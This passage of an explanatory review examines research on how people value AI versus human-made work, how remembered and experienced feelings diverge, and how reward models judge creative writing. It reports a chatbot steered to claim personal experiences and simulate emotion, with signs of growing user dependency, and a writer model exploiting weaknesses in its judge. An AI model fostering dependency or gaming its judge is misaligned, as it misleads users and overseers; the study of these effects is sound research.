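Book buyers face the same uncertainty. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews by readers who suspect that AI wrote a book not labelled as AI-generated. A reader who becomes suspicious only after buying the book may feel cheated, but the sale still counts in the book's favour. The paper also cites research in which people distrusted AI-written content when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI work. Undisclosed AI books could make readers suspicious of every author and so reduce what they will pay for books written by people.

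Labels have changed real purchases in at least one setting. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which customers responded similarly to human and chatbot sales agents until they learned which was the chatbot. Purchases then fell significantly. The customers may have wanted to deal with a person, or they may have trusted the chatbot's advice less.

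### When prices and ratings disagree

The experiments on stories found a penalty for AI authorship, averaging 0.24 standard deviations, while Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on games found almost none. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a lower rating may translate into only a small change in what customers would pay. In Study 3, an overall rating one standard deviation higher went with an extra 15.4 cents, so a rating 0.24 standard deviations lower would reduce the amount by only 3.7 cents. The games experiment would usually have missed an effect that small. In Study 1, a standard deviation in what customers would pay was about 32 cents, so a penalty of 0.24 standard deviations on that measure would be about 8 cents, which the experiment would probably have detected.

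The difference between the products could explain some of the rest. Readers may care who wrote a story because they take it as an expression of someone's feelings, and a paddle game expresses very little. This can't explain everything, because in one of the writing experiments the label also had no significant effect on whether readers gave up $0.10 to read another text.

Larger stakes could strengthen or weaken the preference for human-made work. A couple choosing a poem for their wedding have more reason to care who wrote it than someone reading to pass the time, but they also have more reason to want the best poem. If a poet charges $200 and a machine-written poem is free, they may decide, like the buyers of the cheaper coffee, that they care about origin but not enough to pay the difference.

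An experiment could distinguish between several of these explanations by selling personal poems for real money and randomly labelling each as the work of a person, a person using AI, or an AI alone. The poems would have to be equally good and made as labelled. If buyers paid more only for poems by a person alone, the labels in the games experiment would be the most likely reason it found no preference. If buyers rated those poems higher but paid no more for them, a developer would have reason to doubt that low ratings for AI work predict what people will buy.

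## Studies that compare choices with later experience

In the experiments on stories and computer games, people gave their ratings and prices within minutes of seeing a work for the first time. To learn whether a choice turned out well, researchers have to record how people experienced the result, sometimes for weeks.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choice, and economists infer it from what she chooses. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility in 1789. Economists had ignored experienced utility because they doubted that anyone could measure feelings, and because they thought rational people who wanted pleasant experiences would choose them,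 so choices already contained all the necessary information.

Suppose a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, and one gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility but very different experienced utilities, and a record of which one he uses would not reveal the difference.

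Kahneman and colleagues measure experienced utility from a person's moment-by-moment feelings, which she can report as they happen, for example by moving a slider. The total experienced utility of an episode is the sum of these feelings over time. If a reader enjoys a story at +2 for ten minutes and is bored at −1 for five, the total is 2 × 10 − 1 × 5 = 15.

They derive this rule from three conditions. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged. Feeling better at any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the episode's total. Anyone who accepts these conditions has to rank episodes by adding up feelings over time, once the feelings are on a suitable scale.

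If the value of an episode is the sum of how people feel at each moment, adding more pain to a painful episode can never improve it, and the order of good and bad moments doesn't matter. Order can still change how people feel at each moment, as when a joke falls flat because the punchline comes first, but the sum already includes those feelings.

### The cold-water experiment

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people choose the less painful of two episodes. In the short trial, participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenter gradually raised the temperature to 15°C without telling them. For most people, the last 30 seconds still hurt, but less. The experimenter then told participants that one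 trial would be repeated and let them choose which.

The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and some more, yet 69% of the 32 participants chose to repeat it. In a second experiment with 37 new participants, 65% made the same choice.

In these and similar experiments, people remember an episode roughly as the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and its length hardly affects their memory of it. Among patients who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, this average had a correlation of 0.67 with how bad they later said the procedure was. The correlation with the procedure's length was only 0.03, although some procedures lasted much longer than others.

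The same rule fits the cold-water choices. For 21 of the 32 participants, pain clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, on average from 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. If their pain was 8.5 throughout the first minute and then fell steadily, the short trial would contain 8.5 × 60 = 510 units of pain, and the long trial would contain about 6.45 × 30 = 194 more, an increase of 38%. But the average of the worst and last moments would be 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one. Of these 21 people, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11.

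A natural objection is that people may reasonably care about how they will remember the whole experience. The extra pain lasts half a minute, while a bad memory can last for years and put someone off a medical examination she needs. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors gave half of them about an extra minute of mild discomfort by leaving the instrument in place for longer. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. The researchers wanted to know whether better memories would make patients more willing to come back. In *Preferring more pain to less* (1999), the philosopher Roy Perrett argues that such results pose no serious ethical dilemma for doctors.

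However, the objection is a fairly weak defence of the cold-water choices. When researchers asked people to choose between descriptions of a long and a short trial, almost everyone picked the short one. The participants who had felt both trials seem to have picked the one whose memory they disliked less, without considering how long each had lasted. They probably weren't trying to secure a better memory.

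The objection is stronger for novels and poems. Suppose a reader enjoys 300 pages of a detective story and then finds that the last chapter contradicts the clues. A bad half-hour barely reduces her total pleasure. If she still calls it a bad novel, she remembers how much she enjoyed it but is judging the plot as a whole, and the ending is evidence about the plot.

Kahneman and his co-authors allow for this by applying total utility only where a separate value judgement has established experience as the right standard. They say this excludes some human outcomes. Ben's poem with the false label is a clear example, since even a perfect record of his feelings would not show what he lost.

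### Predicted happiness and choice

Someone choosing a book or a listener for the first time has no memory of how that choice turned out, so they have to predict it. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that people make systematic errors in such predictions because they underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time.

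People might also knowingly choose something they expect to make them less happy. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues studied this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They gave survey respondents pairs of hypothetical options, such as a well-paid job that leaves little time for sleep and a lower-paid job that leaves more. Respondents said which option they would choose and which would give them greater well-being, and the two answers agreed about 83% of the time.

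Respondents' predictions about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped to explain their choices, even after the researchers accounted for predicted well-being. So a choice is a good guide to what a person thinks will make her happy, but she may want other things as well. The reader who picks the human-written poem B although she expects to enjoy A more could be one of the 17%, and she isn't necessarily making a mistake. But both answers were hypothetical, so the survey can't show whether people would have been as happy as they predicted.

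### A month of conversations with a warmer AI

Studies that follow people over time can compare early reactions with later ones. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults. The researchers changed a language model's behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding it made the model warmer and more "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths, from very formal to very warm.

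In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated it from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the other trial, 1,506 people talked to it in a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the formal versions rose by 0.19. The table compares this change with other measures from the main trial.

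| Measure (0–100) | Warm versions' lead over formal ones | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 on average | lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 on average, possibly chance | no clear change in the lead |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 on average | fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 on average | rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
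| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 at the end, adjusted for answers at the start | – |

A model trained on first conversations would have correctly predicted that people would still find the warm versions more engaging after four weeks, but it would have predicted a lead nearly three times its actual size. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about another 12 sessions, but the shrinking might have slowed or stopped, since people may stop getting bored at some point.

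People found a moderately warm version, at half the maximum strength, the most engaging and became most attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical language model released in 2025 was a little less warm than this.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less, as can happen with drugs or gambling. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by participants' ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting mainly by their sadness at the end of each week's conversations. On these measures, wanting grew for the warm versions while liking declined.

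The researchers also looked at each participant separately. For 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign of developing dependency. For 45%, both rose. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a formal one, one more person showed the dependency pattern. This grouping depends only on whether a person's ratings went up or down, so it treats someone whose enjoyment fell slightly the same as someone who came to dread the conversations.

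Sadness at the end of the week is also an imperfect measure of wanting. People can be sad to lose something because they like it, and much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. A better test would require people to give something up to continue. At the end of the trial, participants could leave at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. Those who did had reported much more sadness, which suggests the sadness question measured something real. But users of warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of formal ones.

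The intention to seek AI companionship is closer to what most people mean by wanting. A single session with a warm model had no clear effect on this intention a month later, but four weeks of conversations had a clear effect. However, the 5.8-point lead is the difference between people who had used a warm model and people who had used a formal one. A month with a cold, formal chatbot could have convinced some people that AI makes a poor companion, which would produce a lead even if warm models had created no new desire.

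Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health after four weeks. Users of warm and formal versions had almost identical scores for emotional health, a combined measure of wellbeing, depression and anxiety. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects in either direction. Users of the warm versions felt slightly better immediately after each conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this difference faded over the month.

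*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) found a similar division in survey answers from 467 people who already used chatbots socially. Those with closer relationships to an AI felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly associated with loneliness. Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether the chatbots changed how lonely they were.

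### Choosing a human or an AI listener

Kirk and colleagues assigned everyone to an AI, so they couldn't examine the reactions of people who would rather have talked to a person. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,951 people across three studies to recall a recent emotional experience, then say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant they didn't know. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the study. Those who chose it mostly expected about as much emotional support from it as from a person, and much less judgement.

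In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to talk to an AI or a person for five minutes, regardless of which they had chosen. Participants knew which one they were talking to. The main analysis covers 944 people who shared their experiences.

| Chose | Talked to | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 358 |
| AI | Human | 258 |
| Human | AI | 171 |
| Human | Human | 157 |

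People who chose an AI and got one rated their conversations highest. On a seven-point scale, they were 1.22 points more satisfied than people who chose an AI but got a human. Among people who chose a human, those who got an AI were about half a point more satisfied, but the AI had no significant advantage in empathy, enjoyment or wish to continue. Averaging over everyone would hide most of this difference between the two groups.

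The AI's replies were probably not the reason, because when Shi and colleagues had a language model score them for empathy, the scores did not differ between people who had chosen the AI and people who hadn't. As in the experiments with labels on empathic messages, similar words seem to have felt different depending on the recipient's beliefs or preferences. To predict this, a reward model would need each person's earlier choice as well as the text.

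After the conversation, participants chose between an AI and a human stranger for their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared whether participants had originally wanted an AI or a human.

Shi and colleagues emphasise that contact with AI makes people more willing to choose it again, but the group sizes suggest that contact with a person may have reduced that willingness by more. Among those who talked to an AI, 67.7% had chosen one before the conversation, and the share rose by only 2.4 percentage points afterwards. Among those who talked to a person, the share choosing an AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. The comparison is rough because the question before the conversation concerned the recalled experience and the one afterwards concerned a future experience. A third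 group that talked to nobody would have helped to show how much each kind of conversation changed people's choices.

A longer study, conducted in collaboration with OpenAI, gives better evidence that AI use itself can shift preferences. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, discuss impersonal ones or choose their own topics. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both a chatbot and a human.

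| Conversations | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice of topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The people who discussed impersonal topics also used ChatGPT daily, but their preferences hardly changed. So the shift probably came from what people talked about, not just from becoming familiar with the software. But 2,539 people had enrolled, and the analysis left out those who missed too many tasks or surveys. If people who disliked talking to a chatbot were more likely to drop out, the study would overstate the shift in a wider population. The study also relied on people's statements about whom they would turn to and didn't track their actual choices.

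### What reports of feeling can establish

All of these studies rely on people's reports of their own feelings, and such reports contain real information. In the colonoscopy research, an observer estimated some patients' discomfort every minute without asking them, and these estimates correlated at 0.71 with how bad the patients later said the procedure had been. When researchers randomly assign people to groups, a difference in average reports is good evidence that the treatment changed either how people felt or how they described it.

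Comparing one person's reports over a month is harder. A user who rates a chatbot 80 on the first day and 75 on the twentieth may enjoy it less, or may have raised her standards. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings of the formal versions rose while ratings of the warm ones fell, so the result can't be explained by users becoming stricter in general. But people who got used to a warm model might have become stricter about warmth in particular.

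Participants rated each conversation after it ended, so even these daily ratings depend on recent memory, and an awkward goodbye could have lowered them. The reports also don't cover effects that nobody asked about. Someone can truthfully say that a conversation cheered her up without knowing whether she would otherwise have phoned a friend.

### Learning or distortion

Ordinary learning can explain part of the change in preferences. People who have never confided in an AI may learn what it is like only by trying it. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who had chosen a human but talked to an AI began with low expectations of its emotional support. Afterwards, their ratings of its support matched what people who had chosen an AI had expected. If they chose an AI the next time, they were acting on better information.

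But a first conversation can mislead people about later ones. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions were most engaging at the start, so someone who judged them by one session would be right about that session but expect too much of the next twenty. More experience would correct this mistake.

Experience should bring what people want closer to what they like, so wanting that rises while liking falls looks more like distortion than a simple mistake. A more favourable explanation is that the change resembles a long friendship, in which excitement fades while attachment grows without either friend being deluded. Kirk and colleagues reject this comparison because people also felt less understood over the month and their health did not measurably improve. Distortion is therefore plausible for at least some users, but people could also value having somewhere to talk through a problem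 even when the conversation no longer excites them.

People who saw the two cold-water trials described side by side nearly always rejected the longer one, which is a good reason to call the original choice a mistake. A researcher could similarly help settle whether a user's choice was a mistake by showing her the daily ratings she gave and asking whether she still wants the warm version. A developer could also ask a reader whether she stands by the effect an authorship label had on her judgment.

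People can learn accurately about AI and still compare it poorly with other people. In the five-minute experiments, the human listeners were strangers who typed about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote about 57. A participant who preferred the AI learned how it compares with a stranger in a chat window, but little about how it compares with her sister. In the 28-day study, "human" could mean anyone, and among participants who discussed personal matters, the share who would choose a human fell by 10 percentage points. Shi and colleagues point out that people build and maintain relationships by sharing personal matters. If so, the harm from confiding in friends less often may take longer than 28 days to appear.

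## How well reward models judge creative writing

Researchers report accuracies for reward models on creative writing that range from about 50%, which is chance, to over 80%, even though people who compare two unsigned stories on a first reading should be easier to predict than people who know who wrote them or who judge a story weeks later. Some of this variation comes from the models, and the rest comes from whose judgements the researchers collected and how they used those judgements to decide which answers were correct.

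### Texts without obvious mistakes

Reward models can reach 95% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test in which the worse answer may contain a factual error or ignore an instruction. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested them on pairs in which both answers are correct. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems and fantasy stories to advertisements and CVs.

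An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means original enough to publish. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

Four ordinary reward models, which give each text a single score, picked the annotators' choice 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen general-purpose language models, asked which text was better, picked it 53.9% of the time. Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%, according to the paper's abstract. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging creative work may require explicit reasoning.

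But the 81.8% comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. Ying and colleagues tested three reasoning reward models in two languages, and the six results average about 64.6%. Without the best model, the average is 58%. Reasoning didn't help the general-purpose models either. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, got 48.1% of the English pairs right, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason in this way, got 68.7%. The best model may have done well because of something else in its training.

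The average for ordinary reward models is also unreliable. Two of the four, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English results in seven of the eight genres and the same English average, which is almost certainly a copying error. AceMath's developers built it to score mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge creative writing well. Leaving out both models' English results and AceMath's Chinese results raises the average to 54.9%. One of the remaining models got 62.6% of the English pairs right, although the paper calls the group's performance indistinguishable from chance. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost always score within four or five points of 50%.

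Ying and colleagues also stress how much accuracy varies by genre, with AceMath falling to 18.2% on Chinese poetry. That figure is two out of eleven, and nearly all the other results for Chinese poetry are also multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably only eleven pairs. Random guessing would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, so a few scores this low are unsurprising among hundreds of results for 21 models.

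A more serious problem is that the paired texts differ in length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the paper describes the pairs as matched for length and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of them, repeats the claim. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so some very long texts account for much of the gap in the averages. A judge that favors long texts could therefore score above 50% without assessing style, and one that favors short texts could score below 50%. Testing a rule that always picks the longer text would show how much this matters.

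The annotators' scores also differ from what most people mean by taste. Annotators spent eight hours learning the scoring guide and discussing examples on which they disagreed. They rewarded originality because the guide required it, and might have preferred different writing when reading for pleasure. A model that does badly on this test has failed to apply a shared standard of creativity, but it might still predict which stories people enjoy. The benchmark is decent evidence that many models available in 2025 often missed what trained annotators considered creative, but much weaker evidence of why.

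### Trained writers and general readers

WritingPreferenceBench leaves out pairs on which its annotators disagreed too much. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon measured such disagreement by showing the same pairs to two groups of readers. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the imitated author's work. For 30 living authors, the researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

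Readers then chose the better-written of two passages, one by a person and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. The 28 writers judged each other's work, and 516 college-educated general readers judged the same pairs.

| AI passage | Readers | Odds ratio for quality | Chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with samples | Trained writers | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted with samples | General readers | 1.82 | 57% |
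| Trained on the author's works | Trained writers | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained on the author's works | General readers | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. They compare the odds that a reader chooses the AI passage with the odds that she chooses the human one. If 70% choose the AI passage, its odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the human passage's odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the odds ratio is about 5.4. The table's percentages for prompted passages come from reversing this calculation.

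Trained writers clearly preferred human passages to those an AI wrote from prompts, while general readers slightly favoured the AI passages. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages. Trained writers liked passages less when the software scored them as more machine-like, but general readers did not. A measure of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between these scores and trained writers' dislike. After the AI was trained on an author's works, the software flagged only 3% of its passages, and both groups preferred these passages to the human ones.

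The trained writers may have marked passages down for clichés, or because they recognised them as machine-written. People can still guess when the author is hidden, as they could with the pictures in the Astral Codex Ten test. The study also tested imitation more than original writing. The human writers were paid $75 a passage to copy another author's voice, and the strongest competing model had been trained on nearly everything that author had published. The models date from 2024, so the 27% may understate how well a prompted model would do now.

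The disagreement over prompted passages matters more to a developer. General readers cast 2,850 of the 3,300 votes on the quality of these passages, so pooling the votes puts the AI passages slightly ahead, at about 53%. Weighting each group equally would lower that share to 42%. What a reward model learns from pooled votes therefore depends on whom the developer recruits, much as it depended on the mix of labels in the worked example.

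### The highest accuracy a judge could reach

Readers also disagreed within each group. If two readers prefer different passages from the same pair, a judge that gives one answer per pair must be wrong about one reader's preference. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any judge could reach given this disagreement.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 0 when readers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of prompted passages, κ was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers.

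These figures allow a rough calculation of the ceiling. If a share p of readers would choose the AI passage in a particular pair, two readers picked at random agree on that pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². If readers choose the AI passage half the time across all pairs, chance agreement is 50%, and κ is four times the average of (p − 0.5)² across pairs.

A judge does best by always giving the majority's choice, which matches a share 0.5 + |p − 0.5| of the votes on that pair. The average distance of p from 0.5 can't be larger than the square root of the average squared distance, which is 0.5 × √κ. Therefore

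highest possible accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × √κ

With κ = 0.08, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.283, or about 64%. With κ = 0.41, it is about 82%.

A judge can reach these figures only if readers split in the same ratio on every pair, for example 64 to 36. If general readers were instead unanimous on 8% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, κ would still be 0.08, but even a perfect judge would match only 54% of the votes. So the best possible accuracy lies between 54% and 64% for general readers and, by the same reasoning, between about 71% and 82% for trained writers.

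The calculation also assumes that choices are balanced, which is roughly true of the general readers but not of the trained writers. The trained writers chose the human passage 73% of the time, so a judge that always picked it would be right that often. If κ measures agreement about whether the AI or the human passage is better, allowing for the imbalance raises the trained writers' ceiling to about 87% and the general readers' to 66%. The trained writers' κ is uncertain because only three of them judged each pair. The ceiling also applies only to a judge that has no information about the reader. If people disagree because their tastes differ in lasting ways, a judge with information about each reader could do better.

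It also applies only to individual votes. Suppose 64% of all readers prefer one passage. A judge that picks it will match 64% of individual votes. But if 19 readers vote and the researcher records only the majority's choice, the same judge will be right about 90% of the time, because the majority of 19 readers usually agrees with the majority of all readers. An accuracy of 60% could therefore be close to the highest possible on individual votes by general readers. On WritingPreferenceBench, where annotators had to agree before a pair could enter the test, the same accuracy leaves far more room for improvement.

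### What Reddit votes can show

Collecting many careful judgements is expensive, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses existing votes from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, where people post short stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as better. The dataset has 43,827 pairs for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them.

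Raw vote counts can mislead because a story posted early has more time to collect votes. The researchers kept a pair only if the winning story was posted later, both stories had at least ten votes, and the winner was clearly ahead. Winners were longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained on pairs chosen without the timing rule reached 65% accuracy, despite having about nine times as many pairs. One trained with the timing rule but without the length correction reached 70% and strongly favored longer stories.

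The best reward models trained on the full LitBench data matched the votes on 78% of the test pairs. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched 73%, while small open models matched between 56% and 60%. These results are much better than those on WritingPreferenceBench. The models had more suitable training data, and the two tests also measure different things. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that many winning stories had a surprising twist or a good joke, which may be easier to recognise than a distinctive style.

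The trained reward model was also tested on machine-written stories to see whether its judgements carried over. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote dozens of stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. The workers preferred the model's best pick 57% of the time and its worst pick 41% of the time.

The 78% and 57% figures are hard to compare because the first measures agreement with many readers' combined votes, while the second counts individual choices. As with Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers, even an ideal judge might have scored well below 78% on individual choices. Still, the model was comparing what it rated the best and worst of a large batch, which should have been easy if it had learned what readers like. What it learned probably carried over only in part.

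Votes are also an unusual kind of preference, because upvoting takes almost no effort and a person can vote for one story without having read the other. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people vote partly for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. The training stories all date from before 2023, when nearly all authors would have been human, so the votes contain almost no information about how readers would weigh a story's quality against its having been written by a machine. A model trained on these votes predicts what was popular in one community, which is more useful to someone writing for that community than to a literary magazine.

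LitBench remains a common test for new judges. For example, *EnGRICH* (2026) uses all 2,480 test comparisons and shows the judge each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever story comes first.

### Familiar text and variety

A reward model can predict individual choices well and still make a writer worse, because those choices leave out some of what makes writing good. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things more when they have seen them before, and to judge text to be better when it is easy to process.

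To measure this, *Verbalized Sampling* takes 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset called HelpSteer, in which raters had given both answers the same score for correctness. The researchers then asked whether raters found an answer more helpful when a language model that had not yet gone through preference training considered its wording more probable. They describe the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text)

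where α is the strength of the bias and 0 means no bias. Using two different language models to measure probability, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

This bias can reduce variety even if the reward model predicts raters perfectly. Let β be the strength of RLHF's penalty for moving too far from the original model. If several answers have the same true quality, optimal training raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

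Suppose a model originally produces three equally good jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the power is 3, and the new shares are 78%, 17% and 5%. If the developer lowers β to 0.1, the power rises to 6 and the model produces the first joke 95% of the time. This narrowing, which researchers call "mode collapse", can happen even if nobody dislikes the other two jokes.

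Some of α may not be bias. Familiar wording is often clearer, so raters may be right to find it more helpful even when two answers are equally correct. HelpSteer also covers general requests more than literature. In a poem, though, predictable wording is often a fault, as the trained writers' dislike of clichés suggests.

The loss of variety is a problem even if raters judge every text correctly. When a rater compares two jokes, she records which is better to hear once. A person who asks for a joke every morning also cares whether it is the same one as yesterday, and comparing two jokes doesn't capture that preference. A developer could capture it by showing raters a week of jokes from each of two systems and asking which week they preferred.

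*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the bias towards conventional answers persists as researchers collect more comparisons of the usual kind, and can remain even when the reward is estimated perfectly. But it also finds that models trained to imitate examples, rather than to win comparisons, can produce either less varied or more varied outputs than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

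Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke, to encourage the model to cover a range. In their creative writing tests, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison that didn't focus on creative writing, finds that the method works about as well as asking for many answers at once, and sometimes worse.

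Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and these models might have learned the same preference for the familiar. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of small, open seven-billion-parameter models. They compared how versions from successive stages of training wrote and judged very short stories. Training made the stories easier for another model to predict, by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. It barely changed how much the models favoured predictable stories when judging, with an estimated shift of under one percentage point. The data make a shift of more than about five points unlikely.

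The same experiment included a simpler test, in which each judge compared a story with a copy whose words were in random order. When asked which was better, every judge reliably chose the real story. When asked which was more creative, none of the trained judges reliably did, and one preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time. Larger current models may well avoid this error, but developers should check that a judge doesn't reward nonsense as original before using it to score creativity.

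### Training a writer to please a judge

Judges matter most when developers use them to train other models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied this use for creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 LitBench pairs. It agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of a separate set of pairs, and they used it as a reference in place of human readers.

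They then trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to copy the reference's choices, and used each judge to train a writer. The writer produced two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the writer more likely to produce stories like the winner. The reference compared the resulting writers, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

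Judges that reasoned before choosing copied the reference more accurately at every size than judges that answered immediately. But the immediate judges produced the higher-rated writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

One possible explanation is that the researchers measured accuracy on stories by people, while the judges assessed stories by a writer that kept changing. A judge can be right about nearly all human stories and still have a weakness that the writer learns to exploit. Raychev and colleagues didn't establish the cause. The reference also answers without reasoning, so it may favour writers trained by judges that resemble it.

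Raychev and colleagues' study helps to explain why researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes a judge more accurate. The way a judge learns to reason seems to matter more than whether it reasons at all. Their judge reached 64.7% accuracy when they trained it to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% when they let it reason in its own way and rewarded correct verdicts. Fein and colleagues found that adding reasoning lowered a judge's accuracy from about 78% to 72%, but they had trained the judge to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1.

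Training with a larger judge usually produced a better writer. With judges that answered immediately, a writer with four billion parameters reached an average rating of 1467 at its best stages when the judge was its own size, and 1630 when the judge had 14 billion parameters. On the usual Elo scale, a difference of 163 points means the reference would prefer the second writer's story about 72% of the time. Among reasoning judges, the one with eight billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

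These gains are measured by a model that predicts Reddit votes. Its 79% agreement with voters was measured on human stories, which doesn't show that it is still a good guide after a writer has been trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a copy of it. Raychev and colleagues had no people compare the stories, but they checked part of the result with a second, larger language model. It chose the writers trained by immediate judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

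One reason for doubt is that 94% of the writer's outputs in one highly rated setting had the same opening line. The reference scored each story separately, so it could not penalize the repetition. A reader who asked for a second story would have noticed it immediately.

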